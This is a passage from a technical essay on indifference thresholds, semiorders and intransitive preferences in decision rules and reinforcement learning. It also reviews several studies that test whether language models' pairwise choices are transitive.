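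If the rewards from every arm have the same spread and each arm has been tried equally often, the intervals have equal width and the verdicts in each round form a semiorder. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and ordinary 95 per cent intervals, the threshold is 1.96/√n after n trials of each arm, or about 0.2 after 100 trials and 0.02 after 10,000. Practical algorithms use wider intervals because they check the results many times. The threshold reflects only a lack of data, so with enough trials it falls below any true difference.

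Other algorithms aim to find every arm within some tolerance of the best, such as 0.1, because the user does not care about smaller differences. That tolerance does not shrink with more data. The arms that are hard to classify are those near the cutoff. Two arms tied for best are easy because both belong in the answer, but an arm 0.099 below the best is hard, even though its distance from the best is easy to detect.

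### Slack across ranked goals

Some agents rank their goals by importance, such as a safe journey first and a fast one second. Under a strict ranking, the second goal matters only when two actions are exactly equal on the first, which is rare with learned estimates. Designers therefore often allow some slack on the first goal.

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) presents a route-planning method for cars that can drive themselves on some roads. A rested driver might want a fast route but accept a slightly slower one with less manual driving. At each step, the agent finds the best value for travel time, keeps every action whose value is within a slack η of it, and chooses from these the action that is best for reducing manual driving.

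The agent may give up as much as the slack, η, on the first goal at every decision, so the losses add up. With discount factor γ, the total loss on that goal is at most η/(1 − γ). To limit the total to δ, the designer must set η to (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99, a total slack of 10 minutes allows only 6 seconds per decision. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) say in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that slack chosen this way is generally too tight to express what users want.

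In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) use the tolerance mainly to allow for errors in learning. Their proof that the agent finds the best policy requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' true values. This condition presumably applies only to unequal values, because if it ruled out exact ties, the second goal would have nothing to decide. The agent is then indifferent only between actions whose true values are equal. For larger tolerances, they prove the same kind of limit as Wray and colleagues.

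Tercan and Prabhu contrast slack, such as "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route", with fixed cut-offs, such as "within 30 minutes". With a cut-off, the agent treats any value better than the required level as equal to that level, then compares options goal by goal. Each option still has one score per goal, so the result is a weak order. Under a 30-minute cut-off, routes of 20 and 28 minutes tie on time, but routes of 29 and 31 minutes do not.

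Both versions create problems for standard learning methods. How much more time a driver is allowed to lose at the next junction depends on how much they have already lost, but a standard agent looks only at the current state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that a strict ranking of goals without slack or cut-offs does not cause this problem, as long as the preferences do not depend on the past.

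#### How slack creates cycles

Slack can also produce cyclic preferences. Consider three routes, with travel time as the main goal and a slack of 10 minutes.

| Route | Travel time | Manual driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| B | 26 minutes | 10 minutes |
| C | 32 minutes | 5 minutes |

A and B differ by only 6 minutes, so the agent compares them on manual driving and prefers B. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But A is 12 minutes faster than C, which is more than the slack, so it prefers A to C, and its preferences form a cycle.

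Amos Tversky described this kind of rule in 1969 and called it a lexicographic semiorder. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) state it as a procedure in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*. The agent ranks the attributes by importance and chooses by the first one on which the options differ by more than the just noticeable difference. If there is none, it picks at random. In the example above, travel time alone gives a semiorder and manual driving alone gives a weak order, so the cycle comes entirely from combining them.

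People sometimes choose in a similar way. Ok and Tserenjigmid analysed pooled data on 26 people from Tversky's experiments and a later study and found at least four whose choices violated even weak stochastic transitivity.

The multi-objective algorithms avoid an endless loop because they measure slack from the best available option rather than comparing pairs. With all three routes available, the fastest, A, takes 20 minutes, so the agent keeps A and B and chooses B. If roadworks close A, the fastest remaining route takes 26 minutes, so the agent keeps B and C and switches to C, even though it wasn't going to take A.

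### Drift through small losses

An agent that accepts any swap that is worse by no more than 0.5 can lose much more than 0.5 over a series of swaps. If it starts with something worth 10, it will accept something worth 9.6, then 9.2, and so on, because each is worse by only 0.4 than what it has. After ten swaps, it is 4 units worse off.

The other agent swaps only for gains of more than 0.5. No series of offers can lower its score. If the offers are complete replacements, it always ends within 0.5 of the best one, as shown earlier. But if it is offered ten separate improvements worth 0.4 each, such as better versions of ten parts of a machine, it will refuse them all and forgo 4 units, as much as the first agent lost.

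The limit that Wray and colleagues proved applies to the first kind of drift. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 0.4 at every step adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9), which is also 4. Their agent can't lose more than this because later losses count for less.

Small losses do not always accumulate. If half the offers are better by 0.4 and half are worse by 0.4, an agent that accepts every offer neither gains nor loses on average. It loses value over time if someone selects the offers to exploit it, or if most changes make things worse. The second case is common when the agent starts with something good. For example, a program that already works well has many more slightly worse versions than slightly better ones.

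The cautious agent is safe only if its scores stay fixed. If it estimates both options afresh at every offer, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.2, it has a 1.7 per cent chance of accepting an option that is really 0.1 worse. Over 1,000 such offers, it will accept about 17 and lose about 1.7 units, so the margin slows the drift but does not stop it. Storing the first estimate of each option prevents new errors at each offer, though the stored estimates may still be wrong.

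### The money-pump objection

Philosophers and economists use a similar story to argue that intransitive indifference is irrational. Suppose the tea drinker has cup C, the sweetest. A trader offers B for C, and the drinker agrees because they taste the same. The trader then offers A for B, and the drinker agrees for the same reason. Finally, the trader offers to return C in exchange for A and a fee, which the drinker values at 0.3 grams of sugar. C has 1.4 grams more sugar than A, so the gain after the fee is 1.1 grams. This is above the threshold of 1, so the drinker accepts. The drinker ends up with the original cup and less money, and the trader can start again.

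An agent with cyclic strict preferences is worse off than the tea drinker, because it would pay for every swap in the loop. The tea drinker pays for only one swap in three. Indifference permits the other two but gives no reason to make them. A drinker who keeps the current cup unless another tastes better will refuse B at the start and never lose anything.

Under this reply, an agent's choices depend on whichever option it happened to start with. Another solution is to compare each offer with the starting option as well as the current one. The drinker may then swap C for B but refuses A, because C is noticeably better than A. The total loss never exceeds the threshold. But someone must decide when a new series of offers begins, because an agent that treats every conversation as a fresh start could lose up to one threshold per conversation.

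An agent that compares new options only with its starting point can also lose later gains. With a threshold of 1, it might start at 5, climb to 8 and then slip back in small steps to 4. If it instead remembers every option it has given up, and rejects any new option that is worse than one of them by more than 1, it cannot fall below 7 after reaching 8. This requires more memory than some agents have.

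A drinker who knows in advance what the trader will offer can also avoid the loss, by seeing that the whole series of trades leads back to C minus a fee and refusing the first one.

An agent with stored scores can break ties more easily, by using the exact scores. It may still report that B and C are too close to separate, but it would swap only towards the higher score. The gains and losses in score around any loop then cancel out, however wrong the scores are. The tea drinker could do something similar by comparing two cups with a third to work out which of the two is sweeter.

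An agent whose scores stay fixed is safe from money pumps even if the scores are mistaken, but it can be exploited if they change. If it strictly prefers x before a training update and y after it, a trader can charge it a small fee to swap y for x before the update and another to swap back afterward. Neither choice involves indifference, so a rule for breaking ties would not help.

### Shopping agents with matched products

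Experiments with shopping agents show what decides a choice when the usual reasons don't favor either option. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models shop on a copy of an online store. Each model had two similar products open in browser tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. In some trials, the researchers added a line to one of the pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials.

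In the original pairs, customer ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and prices by at most 50 per cent. The researchers then used pairs with identical ratings, and finally edited the prices in those pairs to match as well. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the chance of choosing a product.

| Model | Higher rating, original pairs | Lower price, original pairs | Lower price, same rating | Seen first, same rating and price | Added line, same rating and price |
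| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | −5.1 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | −4.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | −47.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | −39.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | −12.8 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 92.7 | 0.0 |

Most models relied heavily on ratings. When the ratings were equal, many relied on price, and when both were equal, many followed the added line or chose the product they had seen second. An indifferent agent that chose at random would show no such pattern. Almost all the models with a clear order effect favoured the second product, whereas an agent that kept the first product unless the second was better by a margin would favour the first. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always chose the first product, whatever its rating or price.

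The added lines also changed choices between unmatched products, by about 31 points for GPT-4o, so they sometimes outweighed differences in rating or price. This can be reasonable, since "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving and an expert's recommendation is some evidence of quality. Products with the same rating and price can also differ in other ways, so a model may have had a good reason to prefer one.

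Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the original pairs. The order changed their choices by 4 points, ratings changed them by 5, prices by 9 and added lines by 10. Only the effect of added lines was statistically significant. People did not see the matched pairs, so we don't know whether they would also have relied more on the remaining differences.

Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models apply their criteria in order, rating first and then price. In further tests on six models, a short description of the user could change which criterion came first. For a user on a tight budget, for instance, price largely decided the choice. Larger differences in price or rating had little extra effect, which suggests that even a modest difference was enough to determine what the model chose.

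This resembles a lexicographic semiorder with small thresholds, but a weighted sum of rating and price could produce similar averages. A test for cycles would need at least three products, with ratings that rise in small steps as prices rise. If a model ignored the small rating difference between neighbouring products and chose the cheaper one, but chose the highest-rated product over the lowest-rated one, its preferences would form a cycle, as in the example of the three routes.

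## Telling a threshold from noise in choice data

If an agent repeatedly faces the same two options and picks each about half the time, it may have a threshold larger than the difference between them. Alternatively, it may slightly prefer one but judge too noisily for the preference to show, or it may switch between rankings that disagree. These explanations predict different results for other pairs of options and for repeats of the same question.

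### What each explanation predicts

The three cups of tea, with 5, 5.7 and 6.4 grams of sugar, show how the predictions differ. In the table, the drinker must always pick a cup, each cup's score is its grams of sugar, and any threshold is 1.

| Explanation | B over A | C over B | C over A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score per cup, with fresh Bradley–Terry noise | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Threshold on exact scores, with a coin toss for ties | 50% | 50% | 100% |
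| Threshold on noisy perceptions, with a coin toss for ties | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Two rankings, C-A-B and B-C-A, each used half the time | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With noise alone, the choice rate moves away from one half as soon as the scores differ, whereas with a threshold on exact scores it stays at one half until the gap reaches 1 and then jumps. A researcher can therefore plot choice rates against score gaps and look for a flat stretch around zero.

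This flat-region test needs a separate measure of the gaps between options, in units such as grams or dollars. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same choices doesn't provide one, because the model tends to give nearly equal scores to two options the agent picks equally often, which hides any flat region.

Choice rates at small gaps also look flat when there is little data. At a gap of 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a choice rate of 62 per cent, and it takes about 130 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of telling this from a coin toss. At a gap of 0.1, it takes about 3,100. An experiment can show that the flat stretch is wider than we would expect from how steeply the rates rise elsewhere, but it can't show that a rate is exactly one half.

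Comparisons with a third option can help tell a threshold from noise without a measured scale. If the agent has one score per option and normal noise, a choice rate of exactly 50 per cent means the two average scores are equal. So if A and B have equal average scores, and B and C do too, the drinker should also choose C over A half the time. This holds even if the noise is larger for some cups than for others, or is correlated between cups. Rates of 50 per cent between A and B, 50 per cent between B and C, and 100 per cent for C over A therefore rule out every model of this kind.

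These choice rates do not prove that there is a threshold, because the agent with two rankings produces the same rates. Letting the agent declare ties would distinguish the two. The drinker with a threshold would say that B and C taste the same, while the agent with two rankings would always pick one, though not always the same one.

The threshold is harder to detect in the third row of the table, which describes a Rao–Kupper rater who has to guess whenever the perceived gap is below the threshold. Noise smooths out the flat stretch, so a Bradley–Terry model with slightly smaller gaps fits almost perfectly. If we fit that model to the 64 per cent figure, it predicts 75.3 per cent for C over A instead of 75.8, and it would take tens of thousands of comparisons to detect the difference. Forced choices can therefore reveal a threshold only if the noise is small compared with it.

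### Repetition and fixed error

Averaging repeated answers reduces independent noise but leaves a fixed threshold unchanged. Suppose each judgment of an option's value has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, and the agent averages n judgments per option. If it names a winner only when the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, the margin it needs changes from the 2.77 standard deviations calculated earlier to 2.77/√n.

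The second column of the table gives this margin. The last column gives the margin the agent would need to keep the same error rate if there were also an error of equal size that stayed constant across repetitions.

| Judgments per option | Fresh noise only | Fixed threshold of 1 | Fresh noise and fixed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.77 | 1 | 3.92 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1 | 2.79 |

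In the repetition test, an agent compares the same two options many times. If the options are 0.8 apart, an agent with only fresh noise can usually rank them after 100 judgments, while an agent with a threshold of 1 still treats them as equal. The test works only if there are enough judgments to bring the statistical margin below the threshold, which takes eight judgments in this example.

The last column shows why the test can mislead with a frozen model. The model's training errors don't average out over repeated judgments, so the margin never falls below 2.77. An engineer who accounted only for the fresh noise would use a margin of 0.28 after 100 judgments. The agent would then name a winner between two equally good options about 85 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A margin that doesn't shrink with repetition may therefore reflect errors from training, which only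 new data or retraining would change.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured persistent discrepancies of this kind. They gave six language models a description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms: what is the most the user would pay for an item, and how much would the price of one offer have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another?

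If a model estimates that a user would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $300, and up to $460 for one listed at $340, the second flight is the better deal by $20. The model should therefore also answer that the second flight's price could rise by $20 before the user became indifferent. If it answers that the price would have to fall by $10, its two answers imply opposite preferences.

The researchers asked each question 15 times and looked for the single set of dollar values that best fitted the average answers. They tested nine combinations of product type and user. For five of the models, no set of values fitted in any of the nine combinations, and for Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted in four of them. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 per cent of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, answers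 to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

For GPT-5.5, the remaining error on flights was about $15. A shopping agent that relied on its answers would need a margin for this error, and asking the model more times would remove only the part that comes from sampling. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, so a model that took a tight budget into account could fail it for a good reason.

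### How forced choices hide ties

Most studies of language models' preferences don't allow ties. An indifferent model still has to pick an option, and its choice looks the same as a real preference.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and in most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times in each order. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility is normally distributed with its own mean and variance. This statistical model has no threshold, because any difference between two means moves the predicted choice rate away from one half.

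The fit improved with model size, and cycles fell below 1 per cent of the sampled triples for the largest models. But these results provide little evidence about close pairs, because three outcomes picked at random from such a varied list usually have values that are far apart. Even an agent with a threshold would rarely show a cycle in such triples.

The most direct evidence on indifference comes from the models' position bias. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option that was. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. They support this with the finding that, for a wide range of models, averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out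 choices.

A position bias would have the same effects, even without any indifference. For example, a model could follow the Bradley–Terry formula with exact scores but add a bonus of 5 to whichever option comes first.

| Score gap | Better option chosen when first | Better option chosen when second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.7% | 52% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 26.9% | 63% |
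| 7 | 100.0% | 88.1% | 94% |

The agent has no threshold, although the flat-region test would seem to find one because the average stays close to one half until the gap is quite large. In each order, the log odds of choosing the better option rise by exactly 1 for each unit of score gap, even where the average is nearly flat. If an agent answered "A" only because it was indifferent, those odds would stay the same throughout its indifferent range.

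GPT-4o's choice between money and a car would be a good test case. Someone could raise the amount from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps and record the probability of "A" with the options in each order. If the log odds stayed level over part of that range, that would support the indifference reading, while a steady rise would suggest a position bias on top of ordinary preferences.

### Tests with gambles

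*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tests language models on a task that psychologists designed to produce cycles in people's choices. One of Tversky's sets of gambles runs from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in probability, so someone who ignores that difference may choose in a cycle, as with the three routes.

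The researchers tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles. They wrote each question in six formats and presented every pair of gambles in a set in both orders with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 forced choices. They then compared an unrestricted model with two models of transitive choice: weak stochastic transitivity, and a mixture model in which the agent draws a complete ranking at random each time it chooses.

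A mixture of rankings need not satisfy weak transitivity, but it has limits of its own. If x beats y 90 per cent of the time and y beats z 80 per cent of the time, then at least 70 per cent of the draws must have x above y and y above z, so x must beat z at least 70 per cent of the time. In general,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

With up to five options, any set of choice probabilities that satisfies this for every triple fits some mixture.

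Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions, and none came from the untuned versions. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of them.

We can't tell from these results whether the models have thresholds, because an agent that has a threshold and tosses a coin for ties always satisfies the inequality above. If x beats y every time, and y and z are tied, then z can't beat x, because z would then beat y as well. So x beats z at least half the time, which is all the inequality requires. The other cases are similar.

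A model with no preferences would also pass. If it always answered "Gamble 1", each option would win exactly half of its comparisons once the researchers combined the two presentation orders. By a rough calculation, the evidence would then favour the mixture model over the unrestricted one by nearly 20 to 1, while the test of weak transitivity would be inconclusive. Song and colleagues found that the mixture model usually performed best, and consistently so for the untuned versions. Strong position bias could explain this just as well as changing preferences could.

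### Tests with moral violations

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. For example, a model might compare a student cheating in an exam with a boy throwing rocks at cows. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 pairs for each model and 60 sets in all.

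The models had to answer "1" or "2". The researchers read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling answers, so there was no sampling noise. Gemini sometimes gave probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074 per cent. The prompt asked for only a number, so these low probabilities don't show that the model was rarely indifferent.

Each set went through three tests. Two checked whether a single ranking agreed with every choice probability, one at a level of one half and the other at nine tenths. The third used the mixture model.

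| Model | One ranking, level 1/2 | One ranking, level 9/10 | Mixture of rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

A model's preferences can form a semiorder even if they fail the test at 90 per cent, because the test requires a decisive choice in every pair. Suppose seven options have Bradley–Terry scores one unit apart. The model picks the higher-scoring of two neighbours only 73 per cent of the time, so the set fails. But if we treat rates between 10 and 90 per cent as ties, each option beats only those at least three places below it, and these preferences form a semiorder.

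An agent with a threshold can also fail the test at one half. Suppose the same seven options have a threshold of 1.5, so that neighbours tie, and the agent leans slightly one way or the other on each tied pair. Of the 64 possible combinations of leanings, 43 create a cycle, because leaning toward the lower-valued option on two consecutive pairs is enough. If its leanings were random, the agent would pass only about a third of the time. The 24 sets that failed could therefore reflect thresholds as well as incoherent values.

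Position bias is another possible cause, because each set used only one presentation order. In the example of the three cups of tea, if the first cup in each pair gets a bonus of 1 and the weaker cup always comes first, then A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. If the stronger cup always comes first, the same scores produce an ordinary ranking. In the experiment, reversing the order changed whether a set passed at one half in 8 of 30 cases, and changed the ranking or the violations in 26.

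The mixture results also apply to the Bradley–Terry model and to any other model in which the agent draws a utility for every option from one joint distribution, however the noise is correlated, because these are all special cases of the mixture model. No such model can exactly reproduce 47 of the 60 sets.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, even though Gemini had failed the mixture test on every separate set. They call this an aggregation artifact. An average of sets that fit a mixture always fits one too, but an average of sets that don't can also fit one. Averaging over the two orders also removes some of the position bias, though, so part of the change may be a real correction. They have released all the probabilities, so anyone could test this by averaging only the two orders at each level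 of severity.

### Tests of strong transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, and the person a driverless car should sacrifice. Each of the 1,225 pairs in a task appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

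The researchers measured how far P(x, z) fell short of the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z), averaged over triples. They compared the result with simulations of an agent whose choice rates depend only on score gaps. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

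They conclude that no single set of scores with noise can explain the choices, because all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition of a random utility model, in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The choice rate then depends only on the score gap, and the gap between x and z is at least as large as either the gap between x and y or the gap between y and z.

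Random utility models do not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity in general. Suppose x has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. If the noise is independent and normal, x beats y 54 per cent of the time and y beats z 99 per cent of the time, but x beats z only 72 per cent of the time, less than the 99 per cent the condition requires. The utilities of Mazeika and colleagues also have unequal variances, so they need not satisfy the condition, although Chawla and colleagues cite them as an example that does. Correlated noise can also violate the condition, as in the example of the child who could not choose between a bicycle and a pony.

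#### Several orders or unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several coherent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some probability of choosing by coin toss. That probability is the same for close and distant pairs, so the coin toss is not a threshold. The effective number of rankings is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight, and k if k rankings share it equally. The table compares this number with the excess shortfall, which is how much larger the shortfall was than in the simulations.

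| Model and task | Excess shortfall | Effective number of rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 0.078 | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, city populations | 0.017 | 2.18 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, city populations | 0.0002 | 1.11 |

The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit had only one ranking. A single Bradley–Terry ranking satisfies strong transitivity, even with a coin toss added, so something other than multiple rankings must cause the violations in those eight cases. Unequal or correlated noise is a plausible candidate. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate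 correlated noise from multiple rankings. The last row also shows that a statistically significant violation may be far too small to matter.

Unequal noise would explain one of their own examples fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted rankings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Triples that included Denver broke strong transitivity 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent overall. The model's estimate of Denver's population seems to be much less certain than its estimates for other cities. We could describe this as several rankings or as one ranking in which Denver has a very uncertain score. The second description leads to an interval order in which Denver has a much wider interval than the other cities.

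The moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied rarely fitted a mixture exactly. This need not contradict the work of Chawla and colleagues, who combined both presentation orders before fitting and asked only whether several rankings predict better than one. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking even if it fails an exact test.

#### Direction and size

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. One task was to decide which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of how interest rates move. Weak transitivity held in 98.37 per cent of 11,841 triples, and strong transitivity in 80.21 per cent. In a full comparison of 80 survey answers, 639 of 82,160 triples (0.8 per cent) formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

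The researchers conclude that JEV is more reliable about the direction of a difference than about its size. But the strong form can fail by a tiny amount. If the gap between x and y is 3 and the gap between y and z is 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model gives x a 95.3 per cent chance against y and a 95.7 per cent chance against z. When the researchers repeated identical requests, JEV's probabilities moved by 1.2 percentage points on average, which could easily reverse this 0.4-point difference. The share of failures should therefore come with a measure of their size, such as the shortfall that Chawla and colleagues report.

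JEV could also call two survey answers "equal or incomparable", but it seldom did. At least 27,367 of the 28,040 pairs had a winner in both orders. Because there were three options, the chosen answer could have a probability below one half, and it did in about a fifth of those pairs. Swapping the order changed the winner in 37 per cent of these uncertain pairs, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where the chosen answer had a probability above 95 per cent. Counting only the most probable answers can therefore hide much of an agent's indecision, even when the agent can declare a tie.

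### What failures of strong transitivity mean for thresholds

Without strong transitivity, treating all choice rates below some level q as ties no longer guarantees a semiorder. Unequal or correlated normal noise still gives at least a strict partial order, but a mixture of rankings may not give even that. If x beats y and y beats z 92 per cent of the time each, x may beat z only 84 per cent of the time under a mixture. At q = 0.9, x and z would then tie, even though x ranks above y and y ranks above z.

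Testing moderate transitivity would separate these cases, but published tests of language models mostly report only the weak or the strong form.

None of these studies fitted a semiorder, but some of their data would allow it. For each of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets, we could average each pair's probabilities across the two orders, treat averages between 0.1 and 0.9 as ties and check what kind of order results. Seven options make a much stronger test than four. There are about 10.5 billion ways to assign a win, a loss or a tie to the 21 pairs, and only 763,099 of them are semiorders. A judge that picked verdicts at random would produce a semiorder about once in 13,700 attempts with seven options, but about once in four with four options. As with judges' verdicts, the random baseline would need the same tie rate as the data.

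### Experiments with a "no preference" option

Studies of people have come closer to a direct test. In *Behavioral Variability of Choices Versus Structural Inconsistency of Preferences*, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012) gave people gambles like Tversky's, with the option of stating no preference. They then tested whether each person's answers fitted a mixture of weak orders, in which a person may rank the gambles differently at different times but always has transitive indifference. The answers were largely consistent with this model.

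Allowing ties makes the test much more informative. In a weak order, if C beats A, then any third option B must lose to C or beat A. So in any mixture of weak orders,

P(C beats A) ≤ P(C beats B) + P(B beats A)

The tea drinker violates this condition as strongly as possible. The drinker always chooses C over A but always declares a tie between C and B and between B and A, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Forced choices can't show this violation, because breaking ties by coin toss would raise the right side to 1.

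The result for gambles is therefore evidence against a large, stable threshold, at least for those people and options. A threshold that is small compared with the noise could still go undetected. In the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1, C beats A 60 per cent of the time, while C beats B and B beats A 43 per cent of the time each, so the inequality holds easily. With a threshold of 3 and neighbouring options 2 apart, C beats A 73 per cent of the time, while C beats B and B beats A 27 per cent of the time each, so the inequality fails.

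The same approach works for mixtures of semiorders and interval orders, but these are harder to test because there are more such orders than weak orders. Five options have 541 weak orders but 2,371 semiorders. In 2017, Davis-Stober and colleagues developed a faster method for all these kinds of order, which makes it practical to test larger sets of options.

Suitable data on language models are still scarce. Chawla and colleagues used human joke ratings that included a "neither funnier" answer, but they removed the ratings that gave this answer and required the language models to choose a winner. The JEV study allowed ties, but its tie option combined "equal" with "incomparable". A semiorder treats the two alike, but they may have different causes. An experiment designed to tell a threshold from noise would offer the two answers separately, show every pair in both orders and repeat each question.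 It would also include options that differ by small, known steps, so researchers could run the flat-region test and check the tie inequality on the same data.
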